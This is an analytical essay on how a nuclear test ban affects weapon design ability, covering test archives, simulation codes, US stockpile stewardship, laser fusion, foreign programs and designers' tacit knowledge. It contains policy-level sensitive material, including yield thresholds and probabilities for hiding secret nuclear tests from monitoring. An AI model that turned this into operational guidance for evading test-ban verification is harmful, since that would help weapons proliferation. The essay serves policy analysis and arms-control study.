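A code's agreement with a single test proves little, because its errors can cancel out. Suppose a result is the product of two quantities, and the code puts one 10 percent too high and the other 10 percent too low. The prediction will be off by only 1 percent, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. In a design where only the first quantity matters, the same code will be off by 10 percent. Designers need a variety of tests to expose such errors, so an archive that covers many designs is more useful than one full of repeated tests.

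The 1994 JASON study described stewardship as a combination of new laboratory experiments and simulations "benchmarked against" past data. Drell and colleagues urged the government to create a national archive of information from all past tests before the people who understood them retired. They also wanted the laboratories to document their most important codes so that later generations could use them intelligently. This was urgent because the two design laboratories had only 55 designers left between them, and Livermore's number had fallen from 50 to 29 in five years. New experiments could replace only some of what tests had provided, because a laboratory cannot reproduce every nuclear process in a weapon.

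Designers depended on codes even when testing was legal. The National Academy of Sciences explained in 2002 that designers could never test a weapon under the full range of conditions the military specified. They filled the gaps by calculation, often on computers that were primitive by later standards. The ban therefore made the United States rely more on an existing method, for which it had decades of data.

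### What a faster computer adds

According to the National Academy of Sciences, a punched-card calculator in 1944 did three multiplications per second. The mainframes on which Americans designed much of their present stockpile did ten million operations per second, and by 2000 an ordinary personal computer did a billion, a hundred times as many. Yet the academy expected that, as long as everyone observed the ban, the most advanced weapons would remain confined to the few countries that already had them or that received weapons or designs from others.

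Faster computers were not enough because they correct only some kinds of error. They let designers divide a problem into smaller pieces and model it in three dimensions, which reduces the error from crude calculation. But if the code contains a wrong assumption about the physics, a faster computer will work out the consequences of that assumption in more detail, and a designer without test data may have no way of noticing the mistake.

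A faster computer is much more useful to designers who have an archive of test data. They can compare the old measurements with better calculations and learn things they could not have learned at the time. The academy expected the American archive to go on providing new understanding in this way. Retained know-how can therefore grow after testing stops, and the gap between countries with test data and countries without it may widen as computers improve.

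In the 1990s, the United States restricted sales of supercomputers, partly to hinder nuclear weapons work abroad. If computing power is more useful to countries with test data, these controls mattered most for buyers such as Russia, which had a large archive of such data, and less for countries that had never tested. A country that wanted only a simple bomb hardly needed a computer. Drell and colleagues noted that the first American weapons had required about as much computing power as a pocket calculator had in 1994.

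The leaders' advantage could still shrink. In 2012 the National Research Council expected the technical barriers facing new nuclear states to keep falling as computing became cheaper and relevant knowledge spread. It judged that the difficulty of obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium was at least as great an obstacle as a test ban.

### An illustration: 1,054 tests against 45

The United States has carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, including joint tests with Britain, and China has carried out 45. The calculation below illustrates what such a difference could mean, but it does not estimate what either country knows.

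Suppose that every test were an independent measurement of one and the same quantity, with a typical random error of σ. The average of *n* measurements then has an error of

σ / √*n*

so the American average would be more precise than the Chinese one by a factor of

√(1,054 / 45) ≈ 4.8

Under ideal conditions, if a single test had an error of 10 percent, 45 tests would reduce it to 1.5 percent and 1,054 tests to 0.3 percent. Even then, 23 times as many tests would give less than five times the precision, because each additional test adds less than the one before.

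Nuclear tests had several purposes. According to the National Academy of Sciences, most American tests were for developing new designs, and only a small fraction of the designs tested were identical to those that entered the stockpile. Some tests explored weapon physics or novel ideas that came to nothing. The academy stressed that the United States never tested enough to base confidence in its weapons on statistics. The country relied instead on careful manufacture, regular inspection and the judgment of experienced staff.

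Old tests can also be of little use for understanding current weapons. Drell and colleagues counted about 150 American tests of modern weapon types in the twenty years before their 1995 study. Comparing only those with all 45 Chinese tests lowers the factor from 4.8 to 1.8. This understates the American advantage, though, because some of China's tests were presumably out of date too.

Nor were the tests independent. The same laboratories carried them out with similar instruments and codes, so they may share errors that averaging cannot remove. If *c* is the shared error, the error of the average becomes

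√(*c*² + σ²/*n*)

If all tests share an error of 2 percent and each test also has a random error of 10 percent, the combined error of the average is about 2.5 percent after 45 tests and 2.0 percent after 1,054. The shared error reduces the American advantage in precision from a factor of 4.8 to about 1.2.

These corrections make the American lead look small, but accounting for the variety of the tests would make it look larger. The formula treats a test of an unfamiliar design as another measurement of the same quantity. Such a test may be far more useful for checking a code than a repeat, and a country with 45 tests may have no data on some kinds of weapon that the United States explored thoroughly. The American advantage could therefore be larger or smaller than the factor of 4.8.

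### Predicting a design unlike any tested

The designers of a new weapon have to predict something that nobody has measured, whereas an average summarises existing measurements. The prediction becomes harder the further they move from designs they have tested.

A simple example with invented formulas shows why. Suppose that past tests cover values of some quantity *x* from 0 to 10, and that two codes both fit the results. Code A predicts *x*. Code B predicts

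*x* + 0.001 · *x*(*x* − 5)(*x* − 10)

Between 0 and 10, the two predictions differ by at most 0.05, so instruments accurate only to 0.1 can hardly tell them apart. At *x* = 20, code A predicts 20 and code B predicts 23. More tests between 0 and 10 would do little to show which code is right, but one test at 20 would probably settle it.

The National Research Council applied the same distinction to real weapons. It concluded that under a test ban, a country can trust a new weapon only if the design stays within the range its past tests covered. The main benefit of a large archive of test data is that it widens this range. A country that has run few tests can trust a narrower range of new designs, even if its computers and designers are just as good.

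The leaders may also have had less left to learn. The 2002 National Academy of Sciences report described how American weapon technology reached a plateau in the 1970s and early 1980s, as designs came close to physical limits. The academy thought that if testing resumed, other countries would probably make more progress relative to where they stood than the United States would. This supports the view that the ban protects an American lead, since the United States gave up tests that would have taught it relatively little, while China gave up tests that might have helped it build smaller and lighter warheads. But the academy also thought that China could greatly expand its forces with warheads it had already tested, so giving up further tests would not have stopped China from becoming more dangerous to the United States.

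### What countries could achieve with and without cheating

The 2012 report considered what countries could do both if they obeyed the ban and if they tested secretly. It grouped together countries with little or no test experience because they lack the data and analytical skill of the leading countries.

| Test experience | If the country obeys the ban | If it hides small tests | What would probably require tests too large to hide |
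|---|---|---|---|
| Much (Russia, China) | Maintain its weapons and modify them within the range of its past tests | Check its codes in part and modernise its arsenal | New types of strategic weapon outside that range |
| Little or none | Build a simple fission weapon with confidence, if it has enough nuclear material | Gain experience, and develop inefficient fission weapons that could threaten its region | Modern thermonuclear weapons that it could trust |

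A ban on testing therefore does not prevent a new country from getting a basic bomb. The weapon that destroyed Hiroshima had never been tested in a nuclear explosion, and South Africa later built six weapons without a nuclear test. A country also does not need many tests to acquire a militarily significant arsenal. The National Research Council cited India, Pakistan and possibly North Korea as examples. It thought countries in this group were the most likely to decide that even one large test was worth the risk.

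How much a country could learn from secret tests depends on their size. In the best-monitored parts of the world, including Europe and most of Asia, the Council thought an evader would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the chance of detection under 10 percent. Weapon developers usually want several tests, though, and each one adds to the risk of detection. With a 90 percent chance of hiding each test, the chance of hiding all of them is 0.9³, or 73 percent, for three tests and 35 percent for ten. This assumes the outcomes are independent. An evader who learned from early successes might do better, but one discovery could also lead other countries to look harder.

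Tests with yields below about a ton would probably escape detection. The Council could not identify any significant advantage that a country would gain from them, with the partial exception of Russia. Russia had reported about 90 such experiments from the Soviet period and might find them of some use in maintaining or modernising its weapons.

Secret testing would thus do little to help inexperienced countries catch up. Russia and China know most about hiding a test and could also learn the most from a small one. A country with little experience would be more likely to be caught, and its weapons would be more likely to fail. The Council based these judgments on monitoring as it stood around 2010, with a completed international network and well-funded American intelligence.

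### Maintaining old designs and certifying new ones

All four reviews accept that the United States can maintain its existing weapons without tests, given enough money and skilled staff. It is harder to judge how far new designs can depart from those weapons. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the country could not certify new nuclear designs without tests unless it accepted substantially less confidence than it had in its existing ones or went back to simpler kinds of weapon.

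The National Research Council's 2012 committee was more open to changing warheads. It observed that the earlier report had implicitly assumed that military requirements would not change and that every weapon would be kept as close as possible to its original specifications. By 2012 stewardship had done better than the academy had expected, and the committee thought the laboratories could consider reusing or replacing nuclear components to make warheads safer and more secure. It also believed the United States could bring back weapon types it had tested but no longer kept. France had gone further and planned new warheads based on a concept it had tested before it stopped testing. What a country can do without tests therefore depends partly on how well it can use old results, and the United States had become better at this during the moratorium.

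Critics had worried about this from the beginning. Christopher Paine and Matthew McKinzie worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group whose definition of a nuclear explosion India had adapted in Geneva. In *Does the U.S. Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship Program Pose a Proliferation Threat?* (2014), first published in a shorter version in 1998, they argued that simulation would let advanced states go on designing weapons under the ban. They examined "virtual testing", fusion experiments and the Energy Department's partnerships with universities, and asked whether the science-based strategy was necessary at all. A group of lawyers and activists had raised a related objection in *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime* (Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues, 1995), warning that the new experiments threatened compliance with the NPT article on disarmament.

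Drell and colleagues, writing for JASON in 1994, also warned that the program must not appear to compensate for lost tests with so many new instruments and better calculations that American design ability ended up stronger than before. They thought less technologically advanced countries were especially likely to suspect this, because they would find it harder to appreciate how much the lack of tests limits designers. They recommended openness, including international cooperation and the release of as much information as possible.

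But the program itself gave grounds for the suspicion. The same study assumed that the laboratories would retain the ability to design and build new weapons, in case the country needed them and resumed testing. The 2002 academy report likewise said that stewardship had to preserve the ability to develop new designs. A foreign government could therefore understand the physics correctly and still conclude that American design work would continue.

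The academy nevertheless rejected the fear that the new facilities would undermine the treaty. It argued that even if they worked as well as their builders hoped, the United States would still put only designs with a credible test record into its stockpile. This is a good answer to the claim that simulation can replace tests, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint about design. Arjun Makhijani pointed out in *Nuclear Testing and Weapons* that scientists can design a new weapon without a full-scale test, and that how far they can trust it depends on the range and sophistication of their techniques. Countries with good techniques and large archives can therefore take a new design further than others.

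The reviews support Ghose's argument in Geneva that the leaders could continue to study and adapt their weapons with tools that others lacked, but not her prediction that these tools would take them to a new generation of nuclear weapons. Even Russia and China would probably need several large tests to trust such designs.

### What expert judgment cannot settle

Experts can say that an untested design deserves less confidence than a tested one, but they cannot tell a government how much confidence it needs. In a 1995 speech in the Congressional Record, a US senator called "second-class confidence" unacceptable and said the country should ideally continue testing. Another government might accept a weapon that will probably work, especially if it wants to deter an attack and its enemies cannot be sure the weapon will fail. The National Academy of Sciences acknowledged that other countries might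 have less strict requirements than the United States. If so, a ban limits their new designs less than American standards would suggest.

The size of the American advantage is also uncertain. The reviewers had inside knowledge of the American program but had to judge Russian and Chinese capabilities without it, and no published review directly compares the countries' codes or archives. The claim that a large archive gives a country a wider range of trustworthy designs is well supported, but nobody has shown publicly how much wider the American range is than the Chinese one.

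Drell and colleagues warned in 1994 that it was hard to foresee all the consequences of even ten years without underground tests, and the United States has now gone more than thirty. Inspections and laboratory experiments can reveal many faults, and the reviewers had good reasons to trust them. But a mistake common to the codes, the experiments and their interpretation could remain hidden until someone exploded a weapon.

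## What thirty years of US stockpile stewardship produced

The experts who reviewed the test ban mostly made forecasts, but about thirty years of US stockpile stewardship now show what a rich country did with the know-how it retained. The United States has kept its weapons in service without a nuclear test, altered several of them for new purposes and begun engineering work on a new warhead.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency of the Energy Department, runs the program. Most of the scientific work takes place at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, and underground in Nevada.

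### What took the place of tests

A modern nuclear weapon works in two stages. In the first, conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core, called a pit, until a chain reaction begins. The energy from the resulting nuclear explosion then compresses and ignites the second stage, where hydrogen fuses. Six kinds of work now supply the evidence that the weapons would still function.

| Work | What it involves | What it replaces from the testing era |
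|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Weapon codes calculate how a whole weapon would behave | The test explosion as the overall check on a weapon |
| Laser fusion | Lasers briefly create temperatures and pressures like those in an exploding weapon | Measurements of fusion during tests, and tests that exposed equipment to radiation |
| X-ray imaging of implosions | Very fast X-ray pictures show how explosives squeeze a mock pit | Part of what tests revealed about the first stage |
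| Subcritical experiments | Explosives compress real plutonium without a self-sustaining chain reaction | Measurements of plutonium under explosive pressure |
| Surveillance | Technicians take apart a sample of weapons each year and look for ageing | Very little, since this work began long before the ban |
| Yearly assessment | Laboratory directors and the commander of US strategic forces advise the president on whether any weapon needs a test | The confidence that a recent test gave |

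X-ray imaging is also older than the ban. Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Is a Critical Pillar of the Global Nuclear Arms Control Architecture* (2025) that Livermore has carried out hundreds of such experiments over six decades. Other heavy metals do not behave exactly like plutonium, so designers have to extrapolate from a mock pit to a real one, and subcritical experiments help them do this. NNSA is building two more test beds for these experiments in Nevada. One will take X-ray images of plutonium, and the other will measure how quickly a chain reaction dies out, which shows how far *k* is below 1.

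No yearly assessment has concluded that the United States needs a nuclear test.

### What the program costs

In 1997 the Acronym Institute described stewardship as a $4 billion program, which was roughly its cost for one year and is about $8 billion in today's money. Congress gave NNSA's weapons account $20.4 billion for the 2026 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). An earlier law added $3.9 billion, most of it for that same year. NNSA asked for $27.4 billion for 2027, but the House Appropriations Committee approved $22.1 billion in May 2026.

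These totals are higher than what the country spends on know-how, because the account also covers refurbishing and acquiring weapons and making their parts (Department of Energy, 2025). Research, technology and engineering, the part closest to stewardship in the original sense, received $3.3 billion in 2026, about a sixth of the total. The largest increase in the 2027 request was for factories, especially those that make pits.

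The scientific part is still expensive. In April 2026 NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, asked Congress for $910 million for simulation, $914 million for laser fusion and $1.5 billion for the program that includes subcritical experiments (Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*). Equipment also wears out. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, notes that many of NNSA's scientific facilities are decades old and wants the agency to update its assessment of what they need. A country can store a test archive at little cost, but it has to keep paying for the staff and equipment that make the archive useful.

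### Computers more than a million times faster

NNSA traces its progress in computing from the first machine that could do a trillion calculations per second to El Capitan, which can do more than a million trillion. The table gives measured speeds for some of the laboratories' leading computers.

| Computer | Laboratory | Date of measurement | Trillion calculations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | June 1997 | 1.07 |
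| ASCI White | Livermore | November 2000 | 4.9 |
| Blue Gene/L | Livermore | November 2007 | 478 |
| Sequoia | Livermore | June 2012 | 16,300 |
| Sierra | Livermore | November 2018 | 94,600 |
| El Capitan | Livermore | November 2025 | 1,809,000 |

Over those 28 years, speed doubled about every 16 or 17 months. A calculation that takes El Capitan one minute would have taken ASCI Red more than three years.

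The gain in detail is much smaller. To simulate an explosion in three dimensions, a code divides space into small cells and moves forward in small steps of time. Halving the width of the cells produces eight times as many of them, and the code usually needs twice as many time steps as well, so the work grows sixteenfold. If the laboratories had used all the extra speed for finer detail, a 1.7-million-fold increase would have made the cells about

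(1.7 × 10⁶)^(1/4) ≈ 36

times narrower. In practice they also used it to include more physics and to run the same problem many times with slightly different assumptions, which shows how uncertain a prediction is.

The United States no longer has the world's fastest known computer. China's LineShine, in Shenzhen, overtook El Capitan in June 2026 and kept first place in November at 2.198 quintillion calculations per second (Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026)). It belongs to a civilian centre, and there is no public evidence that weapon designers use it. China had kept its leading machines off the ranking for years before LineShine appeared, so the list was already a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories had. A rival can match American computing speed much more easily than it can match the American test archive.

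The two computers also show that an AI chip cap would be poorly suited to limiting weapons work. El Capitan contains 45,056 processors of a kind that AI developers also use (Lockwood, *El Capitan*). LineShine contains no graphics processors (James 2026, *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*). A cap that counted only graphics processors and similar chips would restrict the American machine but not the Chinese one.

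### Laser fusion

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore is the most powerful tool the program has built. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, explained how it works at a 2026 event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series*. Laser beams heat the inside of a tiny can made of gold or another heavy metal. The can fills with X-rays, which blow off the outside of a fuel capsule. This drives the rest of the capsule inward until the hydrogen inside is hot and dense enough to fuse. Budil uses "ignition" to mean that the fuel releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

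NIF first achieved this in December 2022, producing 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. Its record is 8.6 megajoules, set on 7 April 2025 with 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of just over four (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026)). The laboratory credits a better capsule and better laser delivery.

The laboratories now use ignition for weapons work. On 1 October 2025, a Livermore team exposed gram-sized plutonium samples to an intense burst of neutrons from a 3.6-megajoule shot. The plutonium came from an old W87 warhead and a newly made pit for its successor, the W87-1. The laboratories want to be sure that a warhead would survive the similar neutrons it could receive from a nearby nuclear explosion. Before the ban, they would have needed an underground test to create such conditions. In June 2025, a team led by Los Alamos put windows in the metal can around the fuel to let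 X-rays out, so that later experiments could study their effect on other materials. The fuel still ignited (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach*, 2025).

The record shot released as much energy as 2.1 kilograms of TNT, slightly more than the 1.8-kilogram limit the United States once proposed for nuclear tests, but the United States interprets the treaty as allowing it. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton 2026), a presentation by NIF's director, gives a target of more than 30 megajoules after an upgrade due in 2032. It also projects yields above 200 megajoules, or 48 kilograms of TNT, at a new facility in the 2040s. That is within the range Britain reportedly wanted for its safety tests.

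A small nuclear test differs from a NIF experiment in more than energy. It would have used a weapon's own first stage and shown how its chain reaction starts, which an experiment on a hydrogen pellet cannot do. NIF is more useful for studying fusion and how materials behave under extreme conditions. Debris has damaged its optics, and operators have temporarily cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules. Brunton attributes this to delayed repair funding.

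### Weapons extended, altered and planned

Simulations and experiments matter to the military because they help the laboratories keep old weapons or change them. These are the main programs.

| Weapon | Work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| W76-1, submarine missile warhead | Refurbishment to extend its service life from 20 to 60 years | Finished in 2018 |
| B61-12, aircraft bomb | Refurbishment, with a guided tail, to replace older versions | Finished in 2024 |
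| W88, submarine missile warhead | New conventional explosives and electronics | Finished in December 2025 |
| B61-13, aircraft bomb | A more powerful version for hard and large targets | First unit in May 2025 |
| W80-4, cruise missile warhead | Refurbishment for a new missile | First unit due in 2027 |
| W87-1, land-based missile warhead | A modified W87 with newly made pits | First unit due in the early 2030s |
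| W93, submarine missile warhead | A new warhead | Production due from the mid-2030s |

The pace has increased, and NNSA now counts seven warhead programs running at once. In August 2026, NNSA and the Navy completed the first of a new version of the shell that protects the W76 as it falls through the atmosphere (Jamison 2026, *NNSA, Navy Complete First W76 Mk4B Production Unit*). A month later NNSA (2026) announced that it had made all the second stages needed for the B61-13, seven months ahead of schedule.

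This is good evidence that a country can maintain weapons and change many of their parts for decades without a test. It is harder to know how reliable the finished weapons are, but the US military has accepted them. A warhead meant to serve for sixty years will spend most of its life under the test moratorium.

Seapower Magazine's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026) reproduces a Navy statement that the W93 warhead and its protective shell are the first such program the United States has started in nearly four decades. In 2026 the program passed the review that allows engineering and manufacturing development, so the designers must now complete a production design and show that factories can make it. Officials have said since 2020 that the warhead's nuclear parts will be based on designs the country has already tested, and that it will need no new nuclear test.

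### Did stewardship create new design ability?

US officials usually answer critics by saying that the country has developed no new nuclear weapon since 1992. The critics' best argument holds even if that is true. In 1993 Richard Garwin, a former weapon designer, said that the United States could maintain identical copies of its weapons for decades through sampling, non-nuclear testing and remanufacture. Other American scientists agreed that this would work as long as nobody tried to improve the weapons. Such a program would have used computer simulation, but not subcritical experiments, NIF or the new X-ray machines. If those facilities were unnecessary for identical copies, critics could reasonably suspect that the government wanted them for making different weapons.

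Supporters of the program can reply that identical copies are not always possible. Suppliers close, regulations rule out old materials, and the laboratories struggled for years to remake a material called Fogbank. Every substitution changes the weapon slightly, and somebody has to predict the effect. Modern facilities also help attract scientists who might not want to spend a career inspecting old parts.

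This is a good defence of the facilities, but it also supports much of the critics' case. Someone who can predict the effect of an unavoidable change can also predict the effect of a deliberate one, because the codes, experiments and staff are the same. Any program good enough to maintain ageing weapons through decades of small changes will therefore also improve a country's ability to design altered ones.

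The United States has used that ability several times. In the 1990s it turned an existing bomb into the B61-11, which can penetrate the ground before exploding. Critics at the time called this a significant enhancement. In 2019 it began producing the W76-2, a low-yield version of a submarine warhead. The B61-13 gives the president another option against hard targets. The laboratories gave these weapons new military uses largely by repackaging or modifying nuclear designs they had already tested.

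NNSA now says openly that it wants to do more than maintain the stockpile. Williams told Congress in April 2026 that the agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization". He wanted to demonstrate "novel systems" within two years and deliver them to the military within another two, and he asked for $499 million to do so. Draft defence legislation that year would have authorised up to two new or modified nuclear weapons.

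Williams also said that generations of scientists had given the country an "unmatched understanding" of its weapons. Ernest Moniz, President Barack Obama's energy secretary, had gone further in 2015, saying that the laboratory directors believed they understood nuclear weapons much better than when they were testing. Officials who say this are usually defending a budget, and the Acronym Institute warned in 1997 that weapons laboratories routinely talk up their abilities to governments. But the claim is plausible, since designers have had thirty years to restudy the old measurements with better computers.

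Understanding tested weapons better is not the same as being able to field a radically different one. "Novel" may refer to a new casing or delivery system around familiar nuclear parts, and no one has yet met Williams's goal of a four-year timetable. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) noted that his agency's 2027 budget request also contained no line item for nuclear tests. If official descriptions are right, the W93 will be a new warhead but not one of the "advanced new types" whose development the treaty's preamble says a test ban would end.

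The record therefore supports the critics on design ability. But after thirty years, no public example supports India's larger claim that laboratory work would lead to a new generation of weapons.

### How the laboratories use AI

AI could make design work faster. Williams wrote in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (September 2026) that the Genesis Mission, a government initiative, would use AI, linked supercomputers and classified data to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production. He hoped that being able to produce "bespoke nuclear weapons" quickly would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with new types of their own.

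His main example, Aires Tide, is a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target, not a warhead. The laboratories designed it with a leading commercial AI model running on classified computers, then made it partly by 3D printing. Williams says this took a fraction of the time and money of a traditional program. He was promoting his own agency's project, and a flight vehicle is much easier to test than a warhead because the laboratories can fly it.

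A second example is closer to weapon physics. Livermore built a system of AI agents that took a hand-drawn picture of a fusion capsule and a request in plain English. The agents wrote the input for a simulation code, ran thousands of simulations and produced a new design for a NIF target.

An AI system of this kind can search many more designs than a human team, but it relies on the code to evaluate them, so it should be most useful for designs within the range that past tests cover. Congress has limited information about this. In 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked NNSA for a briefing on its use of AI in weapon design and asked government auditors to review the W93.

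### The French, British, Russian and Chinese programs

France has the program most like the American one. Its six tests in 1995 and 1996 helped calibrate its computers for a 10-billion-franc (about €1.5 billion) simulation program, according to the Acronym Institute. It also built an X-ray machine for imaging implosions and the Laser Mégajoule, a large fusion laser near Bordeaux that opened in 2014. France closed its test sites, unlike the other nuclear-weapon states that had their own. Its new warheads, which use a concept from its last tests, entered service in 2009 and 2016.

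France had carried out only a fifth as many tests as the United States, yet it fielded new warheads without testing them long before the US W93 will be ready. Choosing its last tests with the ban in mind may therefore matter more to a state than what it retains when testing ends.

Britain relied heavily on American cooperation and facilities. It is developing its next warhead in parallel with the American W93, for the same type of missile. Britain conducted only 45 tests, but it can have access to some of the results of about a thousand American tests as long as the United States remains willing to share them.

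Russia had a large archive from its past tests but much less money than the United States. In the 1990s it wanted to analyse those tests and build better computer codes, and its two weapon design laboratories obtained American supercomputer technology even though Washington tried to back out of the deal. Russian officials acknowledged that they were behind in funds and facilities, and feared they could not keep up if the Americans used stewardship to advance weapons research. But Sergei Kortunov of the Russian foreign ministry said that dismantling sample warheads and testing their parts without nuclear explosions was enough to maintain confidence in them. On that view, Russia could maintain its arsenal but might fall behind in modifying it.

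China's programme is the least well known. It has fast computers and a large fusion laser, completed in 2015, with roughly a tenth of NIF's energy. In January 2025 analysts reported that satellite images showed a much bigger laser centre under construction in Mianyang. Rauf assumes that both China and Russia conduct subcritical experiments, but notes that nobody outside those countries knows how sophisticated these are. The United States reportedly offered to share some of its data and expertise with its allies, and potentially with Russia and China, to win acceptance of a zero-yield test ban. No public record shows how much it shared.

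As far as anyone can tell, all five states still have working arsenals, despite very different budgets. The American lead is therefore probably in how quickly and how far the United States can change a weapon and still trust it, rather than in basic maintenance.

### Results that no explosion has checked

Since 1992 the laboratories have checked their predictions against old tests and new experiments on parts of a weapon, but they have not checked any prediction for a refurbished or altered weapon against a nuclear test. The yearly assessments are informed judgments by people who also run the program, and a finding that stewardship had failed would damage their own institutions. But the laboratories long opposed a test ban and would have gained a powerful tool by reporting that they needed to test. They have not reported this in three decades, which is some evidence that they did not need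 to.

Laser fusion is a rare public case in which scientists relied on calculations for years before an experiment could show whether they were right. According to Budil, the Livermore physicist John Nuckolls predicted early on that ignition would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. It took two million. Nuckolls had only simple, one-dimensional calculations, but scientists with modern supercomputers were also too optimistic. They planned to achieve ignition at NIF by 2012 but needed ten more years, even though they could adjust the design after every failed shot.

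An error on that scale is very unlikely for a refurbished W76, because the weapon codes are backed by a large test archive and the United States tested the W76's nuclear design repeatedly. The comparison with NIF is more worrying for "novel systems", which might differ greatly from tested designs. NIF's designers could try again after each failure, but a weapon designer observing the moratorium would not find out that the weapon had failed.

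## What interviews and cases of lost knowledge show about skills without testing

Old test data and fast computers are of little use without people who know when to trust them. American designers learned that judgment through decades of testing, and when testing stopped, some of them doubted that their successors could learn it any other way. If the doubters were right, a test ban gradually takes away part of the leading states' advantage, even if those states keep every record.

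### What weapon designers said about judgment

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi studied how much of nuclear weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff, including weapons designers and computing specialists, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore and mostly between 1989 and 1991. Their study, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, appeared in 1995, and MacKenzie reprinted it almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

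MacKenzie and Spinardi give the everyday example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but cannot explain. Such a skill is lost unless people keep practising it and training successors.

The designers described their weapon codes as useful but incomplete. One said the codes accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. Sometimes they could not explain why a yield fell well short, or why a code gave the right answer.

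Designers used judgment to fill these gaps. Experienced ones had a feel for which parts of a code to trust, and for how ageing or a small manufacturing flaw would affect a weapon. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon type to decide whether a nicked or scratched part was still acceptable. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but could not, because it was "too dynamic".

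Interviewees said a newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One thought the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s total at about seventy. They probably defined "designer" differently, and the JASON study that counted 55 in 1994 may have used a different definition too. By any of these counts, a few dozen retirements could remove most of the experience.

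Designers who say that only tests can develop judgment are also defending their profession, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of the testimony was part of a campaign against a test ban. But laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to argue that computer codes were enough. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, so readers cannot check the designers' claims against particular weapons. Most interviewees had worked on sophisticated designs that left little room for error, and simpler weapons may need less judgment.

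### How simulation changed training and authority

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who did fieldwork at Livermore in the late 1980s, studied how designers earned trust in their judgment. One designer told him that perhaps one in twenty proposals reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears at the reaction to their ideas. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Gusterson compared tests to initiation rites. A young scientist who got a design through review and saw it work in a test gained standing among the senior designers.

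The end of testing removed that route. In a later essay, *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005), Gusterson compared three generations of weapons scientists and argued that those trained after the moratorium were learning increasingly refined ways to study a fixed set of old designs, with little chance to create anything new. Without a security clearance, he could observe careers and status much better than technical skill, so his work is stronger evidence of a change in training than of a decline in ability.

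Several of MacKenzie and Spinardi's older interviewees remembered that laboratory staff came to trust their codes more during an earlier pause in testing, from 1958 to 1961, especially as senior people left. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that staff had severely underestimated how the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, affected ageing weapons, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile.

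A test exposed the error, so this evidence rests on more than the designers' opinions. Three years is too short for a skill to be lost, though, so the episode is better evidence of overconfidence than of forgetting. Designers now believe they understand that effect, and their codes are far better, but they considered the weapons of that period more forgiving than later ones.

In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and former staff to discuss its future. Some feared that, with little or no data, too many people would be willing to certify new or modified weapons, particularly if the designs were their own or somebody in Washington wanted them approved. One suggestion was that, without tests, the United States should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons. According to the record of the discussion, nobody objected. This was surprising because their laboratory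 depended on that ability, although the suggestion may have been a way of arguing for more tests.

### Could a country "uninvent" nuclear weapons?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if countries stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the necessary skills might disappear. The physics would still be in textbooks, but anyone who wanted a weapon would have to reinvent much of the practical work. They also thought countries might lose many of these skills by accident while keeping their arsenals.

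They supported this with the history of earlier programs. In an article for The Independent, they recalled that physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project at first thought producing the plutonium or uranium was the hard part. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

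Later programs had the benefit of earlier results and still struggled:

- **Livermore.** Staff at the second American laboratory, founded in 1952, could read Los Alamos's data and diagrams, but few had designed a weapon. Their first two tests failed, and their first hydrogen bomb produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. They did not have a successful test until March 1955.
- **The Soviet Union.** The spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet scientists needed four years to build something very close to it, slightly longer than the original project had taken.
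- **Britain.** Several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but its program took five years.

These cases are less conclusive than they look. Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. The Soviet and British programs also had to produce nuclear material, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. And the first test of every overseas program seems to have succeeded, which would be surprising if written information and general scientific skill were of little use. The cases suggest that an archive saves a new team some work but does not turn its members into experienced designers.

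MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to exaggerate their argument. Everyone now knows that nuclear weapons are possible, people who work in nuclear power and conventional explosives have some of the same skills, and a country content with a crude bomb might find an easier route. Loss of skill therefore threatens sophisticated weapons more than simple ones. If so, a long pause would mainly erode abilities that only the leading states had.

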